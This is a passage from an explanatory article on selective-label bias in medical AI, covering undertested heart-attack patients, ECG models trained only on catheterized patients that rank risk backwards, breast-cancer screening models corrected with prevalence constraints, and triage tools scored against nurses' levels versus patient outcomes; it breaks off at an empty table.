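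Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for patients whose doctors seemed not to suspect a heart problem at all. Even a frail patient should get an ECG and a troponin test if the doctor has any suspicion, because the results can guide drug treatment and monitoring. Yet in the riskiest quarter of patients, 19.1% had no stress test, catheterization or ECG, and 4.3% of these people had an adverse event. Patients without a troponin test made up 41.2% of the riskiest quarter, and 6.6% of them had an adverse event.

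These results make it hard to attribute all of the undertesting to deliberate choices. The evidence is stronger for troponin tests than for ECGs. In the appendix, which divides patients into fifths, the event rate among the riskiest patients without an ECG is 4.2%, but the margin of error is nearly 4 points, so the true rate could be below the 2% threshold. The rate among those without a troponin test is 6.3%, and its range lies entirely above the threshold.

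### Shifts that test more

The second way around the missing results uses differences between triage shifts instead of a threshold. Triage nurses influence what doctors do later, for instance by mentioning that a patient with chest pain is sweating, so patients are tested more often on some shifts than on others. Which shift a patient gets is roughly random after accounting for the hour, day and time of year. This is like comparing lenient and strict judges, except that the researchers could follow patients' health whether or not doctors tested them.

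They didn't know who worked each shift, but they knew when shifts began and ended. For each patient, they calculated the share of other patients on the same shift whom doctors tested. They then fitted

death within a year = β₀ + β₁s + β₂m + β₃(m × s) + time controls

where s is that share and m is the patient's predicted risk. A negative β₃ means that the benefit of arriving on a high-testing shift grows with predicted risk.

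β₃ was negative and statistically significant. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that for the riskiest fifth of patients, mortality over the next year was 2.5 percentage points, or 32%, lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest. Across all patients, high-testing shifts had no detectable effect on deaths, so the average alone would seem to support less testing.

Doctors' private reasons for not testing can't easily explain the direction of this result, which makes it important evidence. If the untested high-risk patients had all been unsuitable for treatment, testing more of them shouldn't have helped. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts didn't differ detectably in age, sex, income or heart disease risk factors, though their predicted risk differed very slightly.

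However, the size of the effect is hard to accept. For the riskiest patients, the widest gap in testing that the paper reports is between 5.8% on low-testing shifts and 32.3% on high-testing ones, or 26.5 extra tests per 100 patients. (This analysis uses a different sample from the table above, and doctors tested 18.1% of the riskiest fifth overall.) If 43% of those extra tests led to treatment, about 11 more people would be treated, and treatment would have to save more than one in five of them to prevent 2.5 deaths. The researchers' own cost calculations assume that a heart attack kills 20% of patients and that treatment reduces the harm by a quarter. On those assumptions, treating 11 people would prevent about 0.6 deaths.

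The true gap in testing may also be much smaller than 26.5 points. An average shift had 62 patients and about two tests, and the researchers seem to have sorted shifts using those same tests, so some shifts probably looked high-testing by luck. When they measured shifts by other patients' tests, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and a 16.8% chance on the lowest. That difference is about three extra tests per 100 patients, which couldn't prevent 2.5 deaths.

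One explanation is chance. The estimate of β₃ is −0.43, with a margin of error of about 0.39, so a much smaller benefit would also fit the data. Another is that teams that test more also do other things differently, such as monitoring patients more closely or giving drugs sooner. The researchers reply that such differences should help all kinds of patients, not only those at high risk of a blockage. This is reasonable but doesn't rule out the explanation, since close monitoring may help heart patients most.

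The amount of undertesting is uncertain for similar reasons. Testing the riskiest fifth of patients at the rate of the highest-testing quarter of shifts would add 15.6% to the current number of tests. Testing every group that the model's predictions suggest is cost-effective to test, up to the highest rate seen for that group, would add 99.5%. The researchers prefer the lower figure. Adding that many tests and dropping the 62% of tests that cost too much would reduce total testing by 47%.

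Asking doctors to test less would not have the same effect. Doctors on low-testing shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, but they also tested far fewer of the highest-risk patients. Testing rates fell by more than 80% in both groups. Asking doctors to test every high-risk patient would also be a mistake, because the experiment can't show what happens above the highest testing rate it observed. Doctors can also see things the algorithm can't, such as a bruise that explains a patient's chest pain, an example Baicker and Obermeyer give in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care* (2022).

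### What a copy of the doctors would learn

A hospital could avoid needing the missing test results by training a model on decision labels ("tested" or "not tested"). But agreement with the doctors would be a very poor measure, because a tool that never recommended a test would match them at 97.1% of visits and find no blockages.

A more useful copy would rank patients by how likely doctors are to test them. Suppose 1,000 patients have chest pain but only a 2% chance of a blockage, and doctors test 200 of them. Another 200 patients have no chest pain but have worrying laboratory results and a 20% chance of a blockage, and doctors test 20 of them. The copy gives the first group a score of 20% and the second a score of 10%. If the hospital can run 200 tests and follows the copy's ranking, it will test only people with chest pain and find about four blockages. The copy has learned to overtest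 this group and undertest the other, where 200 tests would find about 40 blockages.

The hospital data suggest that doctors do share errors of this kind. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors generally gave too much weight to symptoms, especially those typical of a heart attack, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Among tested patients, symptoms didn't help predict the results once the researchers took the full risk score into account. This makes it less likely that doctors knew something else about the patients with chest pain that justified testing them more often.

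Doctors also seem to use too few facts. The researchers fitted lasso models with different numbers of variables to predict test results. The model that best matched doctors' decisions about whom to test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The extra information in the larger model had no detectable relationship with whom doctors tested, so training a model to copy their decisions would not reward it for using that information.

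Copying doctors' decisions could still remove some of the random variation between shifts, as copying removed inconsistency among New York judges. A copy of experienced doctors might also make smaller errors, because with each additional year of experience, doctors tested slightly fewer low-risk patients and slightly more high-risk ones. But in a 2023 talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer argued that training medical AI on human judgments automates those judgments and can spread their errors more widely. The outcome model's predictions were also flawed, as they were far too high for untested patients. Adverse events and the differences between shifts made it possible to check where the model was right.

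### Evidence from other hospitals

One hospital's doctors may have unusual habits, so the researchers repeated part of the analysis with national claims data from Medicare, the US insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The data include 4.4 million emergency visits between 2009 and 2013. By the same $150,000 standard, 52.6% of tests were wasteful, which suggests that overtesting is common across the country.

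The Medicare evidence of undertesting is weaker. Claims data don't include ECG traces, troponin results or shift times, so the researchers couldn't repeat their best checks. They counted high-risk untested patients who later had an adverse event, and from this estimated that hospitals should add tests equal to at least 17.9% of the current number. The estimate is cautious only if missed blockages caused those events.

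One of the paper's event rates is also probably wrong. Among untested patients in the riskiest group, 3.8% had a diagnosed event and another 1.5% died, for a total of 5.3%. The paper gives the same rate for all untested Medicare patients, but the riskiest group's rate should be higher, because the appendix reports that events rise with predicted risk. If the overall rate is right, the 2% threshold is little help in this population, because the average untested patient is well above it.

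*Temporal Trends and Clinical Implications of Cardiac Troponin Testing in Emergency Departments* (2026), which covers 727,772 visits from 2017 to 2023, found a large increase in cheap screening. Doctors ordered troponin tests for about 95% of high-risk patients throughout, while the rate for low-risk patients rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. If testing increased similarly at other hospitals, fewer high-risk patients may now go entirely unsuspected than in 2010–2015. However, the study defines risk differently and measures troponin tests rather than catheterizations.

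### Trials of AI advice

Only a trial can show whether doctors would make better decisions with a risk score. RAPIDxAI, a trial of a different AI tool, randomly assigned 12 emergency departments in South Australia to use it or provide usual care. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), all 3,029 patients had raised troponin levels. Among those not classed as having a heart attack caused by a new clot, 5.2% had an invasive examination of the heart's arteries in departments with the tool, compared with 9.4% in departments without it. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in departments with the tool had died of heart disease, had a heart attack or returned to the hospital unexpectedly with heart trouble, compared with 26.4% in the other departments.

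This result supports the idea that AI advice can reduce unnecessary testing without obvious harm. The trial can't show whether a tool would help with undertesting, because doctors already had an abnormal blood test for every patient in it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer worried most about patients whom nobody suspected of having a heart attack.

Doctors may also ignore a risk score, as judges often do. In MARS-ED, a randomized trial in the Dutch city of Maastricht, doctors saw a general machine learning risk score after making an initial plan. The score predicted patients' outcomes well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but ReachMD, a medical news outlet, reports that doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. A heart attack score that comes with a recommendation for a specific test might influence doctors more, especially if they see it before making a plan.

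Baicker and Obermeyer wrote in 2022 that a randomized trial of the heart attack algorithm was under way. The National Bureau of Economic Research describes a trial that will put an existing prediction model into clinical care. NIH's *Project 1* (2024), a US government grant record, names the project HEARTSPOT and gives an end date of August 2029. No results appear to have been published yet. The grant focuses on patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, who may have trouble describing their symptoms. The original study excluded people with dementia, so its results are a poor guide to how well the algorithm will work for these patients.

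## Heart models trained only on the patients doctors tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's first model greatly overestimated the risk of untested patients, but a model that overestimates risk can still rank patients in the right order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper by Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, describes a worse failure. Three models trained on ECGs from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization ranked such patients well, but among untested patients, they tended to give lower scores to those who went on to have serious heart trouble.

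The data come from emergency visits to one urban academic hospital. Doctors catheterized the patient within ten days of 2,437 visits, and 32.7% of these visits led to a stent or bypass surgery. After 65,854 other visits, the patient had neither a catheterization nor a stress test.

The researchers started with three foundation models, which other groups had trained on large collections of ECGs. They trained each one further to predict a stent or bypass, using only catheterized patients. Untested patients have no such result, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted adverse events in the next 30 days. The table gives each model's AUROC.

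| Model | Catheterized: stent or bypass | Untested: any adverse event | Untested: event with positive troponin | Untested: death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.497 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.385 | 0.387 |

ECGFlow's AUC of 0.381 means that it ranks a patient who had an adverse event below one who didn't 62% of the time. Eight of the nine results for untested patients are clearly below 0.5, and the ninth is no different from guessing. Reversing ECGFlow's scores would raise its AUC to 0.619, but a hospital would know to do that only if it had followed up its untested patients.

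Schubert and Obermeyer, in *ACS-BenchWork*, released a public dataset that labels emergency ECGs with catheterization results, because existing datasets contained only cardiologists' readings of the ECG. Using an outcome instead of a human judgment as the training label seemed to be an improvement, but doctors still decided which patients had a catheterization and therefore a result.

### Why a normal ECG can look dangerous

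Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors seldom catheterize a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. Those other signs often point to disease, so disease is common among catheterized patients with a normal ECG. A model trained only on tested patients' ECGs and catheterization results will therefore associate a normal ECG with disease. But most untested patients with a normal ECG had no other warning signs, so for them it is a good sign.

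Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 50 patients have hidden disease, which the ECG can't show. Another 190 patients in the abnormal group have disease that the ECG does show. When the ECG is normal, doctors test 60% of patients with hidden disease and 4% of everyone else. When it is abnormal, they test 90% of patients with hidden disease and 60% of everyone else.

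| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 68 | 615 |
| Disease among tested | 30 (44%) | 159 (26%) |
| Untested | 932 | 385 |
| Disease among untested | 20 (2%) | 81 (21%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would rate patients with a normal ECG as higher risk than those with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are at about ten times the risk of those with a normal one. If the model used only whether the ECG was normal, its AUROC would be 0.54 among tested patients and 0.22 among untested ones.

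Schubert and colleagues derive the general pattern from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of patients with hidden disease. For patients with a given ECG, let a be the chance of a test if they have hidden disease and b the chance if they don't. Then

odds of hidden disease if tested = π / (1 − π) · a / b

odds of hidden disease if untested = π / (1 − π) · (1 − a) / (1 − b)

For a normal ECG, a / b is 0.60 / 0.04, or 15. The odds of hidden disease are therefore 15 times as high among tested patients, rising from 0.05 / 0.95 to 0.79, which is a probability of 44%. For an abnormal ECG, a / b is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 5% to 7%. Among tested patients, hidden disease therefore seems 37 percentage points more common with a normal ECG, although it is equally common in both groups overall. Visible disease is only about 19 points more common with an abnormal ECG, so the ranking reverses.

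The reversal requires both hidden disease and selective testing. If doctors tested at random, *a* would equal *b*, and hidden disease would add the same 5% to both groups. Without hidden disease, the model would learn only the visible signs, which mean much the same thing in tested and untested patients.

### Varying the testing policy in a simulation

The researchers also simulated patients whose true condition they knew. Each patient has an ECG signal between 0 and 1. Among patients without hidden disease, the chance of visible disease rises with the signal from 5% to 35%. Hidden disease is equally common at every signal. A separate warning sign, available to doctors but not to the model, appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Under the targeted policy, doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign and between 5% and 90% of the rest, depending on their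 ECG signal.

The researchers then mixed this policy with random testing in different proportions, with hidden disease making up 70% of all cases. A little targeting slightly improved the model's AUROC among untested patients, because it removed some of the hidden cases that the ECG couldn't predict. But the AUROC fell sharply once the targeted policy made up more than about 40% of the mix, dropping below 0.5 at around 60% and reaching 0.38 under full targeting. When the researchers kept full targeting and varied the share of hidden disease, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once that share reached 35–40%.

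They calculated these scores from the simulation's known probabilities, so each score is the exact risk among tested patients with the same ECG. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't have prevented the reversal. A score for visible disease alone stayed above 0.5 throughout.

The thresholds don't apply to a real hospital. When hidden disease makes up 70% of cases, about 45% of the simulated patients are ill, and doctors test about 63% of them all under full targeting. The real data had 27 untested visits for every visit that led to a catheterization.

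Reweighting, which lenders use to make approved borrowers represent rejected applicants, doesn't help if the weights depend only on the ECG. All 68 tested patients with a normal ECG would get the same weight, so their disease rate would stay at 44%. In the simulation, the AUROC was 0.378 with or without such weights.

It rose to 0.638 when the weights also accounted for the warning sign. In the example, an analyst who knew each patient's true chance of being tested would count each tested patient with a normal ECG and hidden disease as 0.40 / 0.60, or two-thirds of a patient, and each one without disease as 0.96 / 0.04, or 24 patients. The 30 people with disease then count as 20 and the 38 without it as 912, exactly as in the untested group. But this correction requires a record of whatever worried the doctor, and a hospital that had one could give it to the model.

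### Training on disease that the ECG can show

Training on visible disease alone also gave an AUROC of 0.638 in the simulation. To try this on real patients, Schubert and colleagues used 17,958 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China. All of these patients had undergone an invasive examination of their arteries, and the records distinguish several kinds of heart disease:

- An occlusion heart attack, in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked.
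- A STEMI, a heart attack with ST elevation on the ECG.
- An NSTEMI, a heart attack without ST elevation.
- Unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but troponin tests detect no damage. The ECG can be normal.

The researchers trained one model for each of these and another for acute coronary syndrome, which covers STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina. They then applied the models, without further training, to the emergency patients in the first experiment. The table gives each model's AUROC.

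| Training target | Chongqing: own target | Catheterized: stent or bypass | Catheterized: adverse events | Untested: adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion heart attack | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

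A hospital that chose the model that best predicted stents and bypasses among catheterized patients would pick the one for acute coronary syndrome. Among untested patients, that model is little better than guessing, and the three heart attack models do much better. Selective labels can therefore make a model look better than it is and lead a hospital to choose the wrong one.

The researchers also divided untested patients into ten equal groups by each model's score. With the occlusion model, the share of patients who had an adverse event rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring group to 30.5% in the highest. With the unstable angina model, it fell from 34.3% to 5.7%, so a hospital that tested the highest-scoring tenth would pick some of its safest patients. The acute coronary syndrome model seems to combine the two patterns, with more events in the lowest- and highest-scoring groups than in the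 middle. Unstable angina made up 70% of the cases in its training data.

### Other explanations for the reversal

A simpler explanation may account for part of the unstable angina result. In the Chongqing data, the numbers of patients with STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina add up exactly to the total for acute coronary syndrome, so no patient has two of these diagnoses. Every STEMI or NSTEMI patient is therefore a negative example for the unstable angina model, which would learn to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack even if doctors had tested everyone. The table supports this, because the model's AUROC for adverse events was already down to 0.402 among catheterized patients. It was lower still among untested patients, at 0.310, and selective testing may explain that further drop.

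The three models in the first experiment don't have this problem, because a heart attack patient who received a stent was a positive example. But the researchers compared stents and bypasses among tested patients with adverse events among untested ones. Heart failure, for instance, can make an ECG abnormal and raise the risk of death without any blockage to open. If many catheterized patients had such a condition, a model could correctly learn that patients with similar ECGs were less likely to receive a stent, and then give low scores to untested patients who were close to death. Results for adverse events among catheterized patients would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives them only for the Chongqing models.

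The untested patients also seem to have been unusually ill. They had an adverse event after 12.7% of visits, compared with 1.1% in the untested group that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied. Part of the difference is that everyone here had an ECG, so doctors had some reason to check the heart. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also removed patients whose heart damage doctors had already recognized. If this group still includes such patients, many of the events may reflect illness that doctors knew about and chose not to treat with a stent. Even without such patients, adverse events within 30 days would be only a proxy for missed disease.

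All the untested patients came from one hospital, so the agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking. The hospital data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish that selective testing is the main cause.

The advice to choose a target that the inputs can reveal is sensible under any of these explanations. But a model for occlusion heart attacks isn't designed to find unstable angina, so doctors would still need another way to detect it. For diseases that the ECG can't show, the researchers suggest adding symptoms and blood tests to the inputs. They expect a similar problem with mammograms, which can fail to show invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. Doctors may find it through other scans or symptoms, and a model trained on biopsy results would then learn from cancers that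 the mammogram doesn't show.

### Adding facts about the whole population

Balachandar and colleagues found a similar false pattern in their study of younger British women. The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Women under 40 at the start of the ten-year study were still under 50 at the end, so those who had a mammogram often had a particular reason for it. Many of the women who started at 40 or older had one because they turned 50. A model trained only on tested women learned that cancer risk rises with age and then falls sharply, when it actually keeps rising. Being young, like having a normal ECG, made a test unlikely unless there was some other cause for concern.

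Their remedy is to model testing and disease together, for every woman in the data:

risk score = weighted sum of recorded features + Z

chance of cancer = σ(risk score)

chance of a test = σ(α · risk score + other influences)

Here σ turns a score into a probability, Z is private information, and α measures how strongly testing depends on risk. The recorded features are age, race, deprivation, height, genetic risk, age at first period and any earlier biopsy. Because Z affects both testing and cancer, tested women in the model can be at higher risk than untested women with the same features. Heckman's correction is a special case of the researchers' general framework.

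Many combinations of weights would fit the data about equally well, so the researchers added two constraints. The prevalence constraint sets the average risk among all the women at the national figure of 2%. For the expertise constraint, they assumed that certain features, such as height, affect testing only through risk. They didn't apply it to age, race, deprivation or genetic risk, because screening rules, unequal access to care or missing genetic information could affect testing separately from risk.

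With the prevalence constraint, the false age pattern disappeared. Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth by predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who attended a later follow-up visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, so the ranking didn't reverse. This accuracy is modest, but two established breast cancer models had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.59 in earlier work.

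The researchers also left family history out of the model and used it as a check. Of the women with the most worrying private information, as estimated by the model, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of those with the least worrying. The model's estimates also suggested that doctors tested women at high genetic risk less often than their risk justified, perhaps because nobody had their genetic results at the time.

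Balachandar and colleagues found that simpler methods did worse. Reweighting the tested women kept the false age pattern, as did training more flexible models only on them. Treating every untested woman as healthy removed the pattern but lowered the AUROC to 0.60. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) warn of a related unfairness when doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk, because the labels for the less-tested group will be more biased.

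The follow-up results are encouraging, but they cover only the untested women who came back, and a woman with undetected cancer would still count as healthy. The assumed prevalence could also be wrong for these volunteers, though raising or lowering the number of cancers among untested women by 50% changed the estimates little.

### Whether prevalence would fix the ECG models

In the example with 2,000 patients, a model trained on tested patients would predict about 511 cases of disease among the untested. If the hospital knew from another source that 290 of the 2,000 were ill, it could subtract the 189 that doctors found. That would leave 101 cases among the untested, so the model's total would be about five times too high.

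The hospital still wouldn't know which untested patients were ill. If all 101 ill patients had normal ECGs, 11% of untested patients with a normal ECG would have disease and none of those with an abnormal one would. If all 101 had abnormal ECGs, the rates would be 0% and 26%. One average for the whole population therefore can't show which ECG group has the higher rate of disease among untested patients. The hospital would need separate averages for each kind of ECG, or further assumptions like those in the breast cancer study.

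Without further assumptions, an analyst can report the whole range of possible answers. In *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023) consider every way of reweighting the observed people that matches known population averages, then report the highest and lowest answers. They applied the method to insurance claims, which omit people who never sought care, to study disparities in the burden of COVID-19. Each additional known average can narrow the range. The method requires every kind of person to have some chance of appearing in the data.

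Even the average prevalence of heart disease among emergency patients may be hard to find. Balachandar and colleagues list several sources of prevalence estimates, including antibody surveys, autopsies and administrative health records. None of these offers an obvious way to count unstable angina among people who arrive with chest pain and go home without a catheterization. Their software would also be hard to use on ECGs. They fitted seven kinds of recorded features and say that their method probably wouldn't scale to very large inputs, whereas each Chongqing ECG contains 60,000 measurements. A faster estimation method might solve that problem, but researchers would still need a prevalence estimate.

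Later work has tried other ways to use the untested cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model. Some of the researchers from the breast cancer study have since combined a small amount of unbiased data with a large amount of biased data. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) used 9.6 million complaints from New York City residents about problems like rats and damaged streets, and about a million government inspection ratings. They removed inspections that seemed to be responses to complaints, so the remaining ratings wouldn't depend on who had complained. Predictions from both sources together correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the actual inspection ratings as predictions from complaints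 alone.

The medical equivalent would be to test some patients for reasons unrelated to their risk. Random catheterizations would be hard to justify because the procedure can cause a stroke. A hospital would need a safer test that also detects blockages. Without one, the hospital has to judge its models by what later happens to the people it sent home.

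## Emergency triage scored against nurses or against what happened to patients

Everyone who stays to be seen in an emergency department gets a triage level, and the hospital usually records what happens to them next. Researchers testing an AI triage tool therefore have few missing outcomes to fill in. The difficulty is that a patient's outcome depends on the care they received, which depends partly on their triage level.

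Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a set of rules that sorts patients into five levels. The table follows the summary of these rules given to language models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026). The last column covers the 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California that Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*.

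| Level | Rule | Share of Kaiser visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening condition | 0.6% |
| 2 | High risk or severe distress | 17.5% |
| 3 | Will need two or more resources | 61.4% |
| 4 | Will need one resource | 19.7% |
| 5 | Will need no resources | 0.8% |

A resource is a type of test or treatment, such as laboratory tests, x-rays or intravenous fluids. Five different blood tests count as one resource, and pills or a splint count as none. At levels 3 to 5, the nurse is therefore predicting what a doctor will later order.

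An analyst can score a triage tool by how often it matches the triage level the nurse recorded, which is a decision label. The analyst can instead check whether the tool identifies patients who later die, enter intensive care or have emergency surgery.

### Matching the recorded level

Many recent studies of language models score them against nurses' decisions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows a model two patients at a time and treats the nurse's ESI levels as the ground truth. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* counts how often the model's answer exactly matches the recorded level. It tests two situations, one where a member of the public enters only symptoms and one where a clinician also has the first clinical measurements.

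The nurse has more information than the model in such comparisons. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, the model receives vital signs, a pain score, a short description of the complaint and some personal details. A nurse can also see that the patient is pale or struggling to breathe, so some disagreements will reflect what only the nurse could observe.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* uses both standards. The researchers gave seven language models the records of 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Emergency physicians had assigned the ESI levels, asking a senior colleague when unsure. The researchers measured how well each model matched the physicians and how well it predicted hospital admission.

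DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the physicians, with an exact match in 61.7% of cases. GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the scoring method is still in use.

The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two levels) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

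A gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. The best models had a kappa of about 0.467, so their average squared gap was 53% of what chance would produce. Whether that is good depends on how well two physicians would agree about the same patients. Sax and colleagues cite several studies in which nurses' judgment made ESI levels less consistent from one nurse to another. But triage normally produces only one level per patient, so that inconsistency can't be measured from ordinary hospital records.

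A model can also score well on agreement by making the same mistakes as nurses. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint* describes models that fixate on the patient's first complaint and fail to use later evidence. Doctors at the hospital that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied also gave too much weight to symptoms. If triage nurses do the same, a model with this fault will match them more often than one without it.

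One way to avoid relying on individual nurses' judgments, which may be wrong, is to score everyone against the triage scale itself. Lansiaux (2025), in *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models*, compared three AI models and the triage nurses with a reference level on the French national scale. On a composite score, where higher is better, the language model got 2.5 and the nurses got −4.3. The other two models also beat the nurses. The composite has no natural unit, so the practical size of the gap is hard to judge. Also, if the scale's rules are poor, a tool may apply them more exactly than nurses do without making patients any safer.

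### How good the human standard is

Sax and colleagues judged each triage level by the care that followed. Level 3 was not urgent enough if doctors later had to perform a critical intervention, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, and too urgent if the patient used fewer than two resources.

By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, setting it too high in 28.9% and too low in 3.3%. Only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention had received level 1 or 2. Among about 28,400 patients who needed lifesaving care within an hour of arrival or died in the department, nurses had put 46.8% at level 2, one step too low, and 14.1% at levels 3 to 5.

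Given these results, simple agreement with nurses seems to be a poor way to tell good triage tools from bad ones. A tool that always chose the level Sax and colleagues consider correct would have matched the Kaiser nurses in 67.8% of visits, only about six points more than the 61.4% for a useless tool that put everyone at level 3. Weighted kappa would give the useless tool a zero, but the tool that always chose the correct level would still fall short of a perfect score.

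The 32.2% includes some errors that no nurse or AI tool could have avoided. Sax and colleagues point out that their comparison assumes the nurse knew exactly what care the patient would need. Suppose a man arrives confused after a blow to the head, and the nurse sensibly assigns level 2. If one scan is normal and he recovers without further treatment, he has used a single resource, and the study counts level 2 as too high. Error rates in earlier studies ranged from 12% to 45%, partly because the studies defined errors differently.

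The standard also depends on what doctors chose to do. A nurse may give level 3 to someone who needs only an x-ray. If the doctor then orders blood tests as well, perhaps because level 3 patients usually get them, the patient has used two resources, so the nurse's level becomes correct. Sax and colleagues suspect that high triage levels influence how much doctors order. The rate of overtriage varied 2.5-fold between hospitals, and some of that variation may come from differences in how freely their doctors order tests.

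A triage level can also look wrong because the patient's condition changed during the wait. Among level 3 patients who turned out to need a critical drug, about half received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those given glucose were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Some may have arrived with normal blood sugar that fell while they waited without food. Sax and colleagues suggest that assigning such patients to level 2 would allow earlier glucose checks and meals, which might prevent some of these emergencies. Patients whose emergencies were prevented would not need the glucose, so their records would contain less evidence that level 2 was right.

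Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. After adjustment for other recorded features, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to get a triage level that was too low, and 4.6% more likely to get one that was too high. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients with the same needs, some correct levels will look too high. If they also intervene less, some levels that were too low will look correct, so the true gap in undertriage could be larger than 18.5%.

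The researchers checked their definitions against 200 patient records. The reviewers, the same eight clinicians who had written the definitions, agreed with the computer's result 96% of the time. Their agreement shows that the computer applied the definitions as intended, but it is weaker evidence that other clinicians would accept them.

### Outcomes that are also decisions

Studies of how well the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) identifies critically ill patients commonly use admission to intensive care or death soon after the visit as the outcome (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*). Death is the only one of the usual outcomes that is not someone's decision. A doctor decides who needs emergency surgery, and whether a patient goes to intensive care can depend on how many beds are free.

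Those doctors know more than the triage nurse did, because they have examined the patient and seen test results. So their decisions are a better standard than the nurse's, but a model trained on them will still learn the doctors' habits.

Ordinary hospital admission is further from a true outcome. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* used 1.8 million emergency visits, 17.5% of which ended in admission. Triage nurses also made predictions for 46,912 visits before anyone knew the result. The best model had an AUROC of 0.894, but its inputs included the nurse's ESI level and written notes, so part of its success comes from the nurses' own judgment.

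Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency doctors' admission decisions varied as much as twofold. Suppose one doctor admits 10 of every 100 similar patients and another admits 20. A model trained on both will predict a 15% admission rate. That may be an accurate forecast, which is what a manager needs to plan how many beds to staff tonight. But it doesn't measure how many of the 100 patients needed a bed, so admission is only a proxy outcome for a nurse deciding who can wait.

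### When good care hides the danger

Death is harder to dispute, but the care a patient receives can change it. Let C = 1 if the patient gets urgent care and C = 0 if not. Let Y(1) be what would happen with urgent care and Y(0) what would happen without it. The hospital records

Y = C · Y(1) + (1 − C) · Y(0)

In the bail data, the outcome was missing for everyone the judge detained. In the triage data, every patient has an outcome, but for those who got urgent care it is Y(1), the outcome with that care. A triage nurse needs to know Y(0), the danger if the patient is left to wait.

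*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. This was because doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team considered it too risky to use because nobody could check it for similar patterns.

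Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. If 95 out of 100 receive intensive care, about six of the 100 die. If 10% of other pneumonia patients die, the asthma patients have the lower death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would take away the intensive care that kept asthma patients' death rate low, and that rate could rise to 20% or more. Testing the model on old records wouldn't reveal the problem, because asthma patients in those records did die less often.

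The selective labels problem would also affect an estimate of Y(0) based on the five asthma patients who didn't get intensive care, because doctors probably had a reason for treating those five differently, such as a mild case.

A model can even look better after its use has harmed patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) call such models harmful self-fulfilling prophecies in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose an intensive care unit treats two types of patient, and 60 out of 100 patients of the first type die, compared with 30 out of 100 of the second. A model learns these rates, and the hospital decides to save its beds for patients with a good chance of survival, so it stops admitting the first type to intensive care.

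| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
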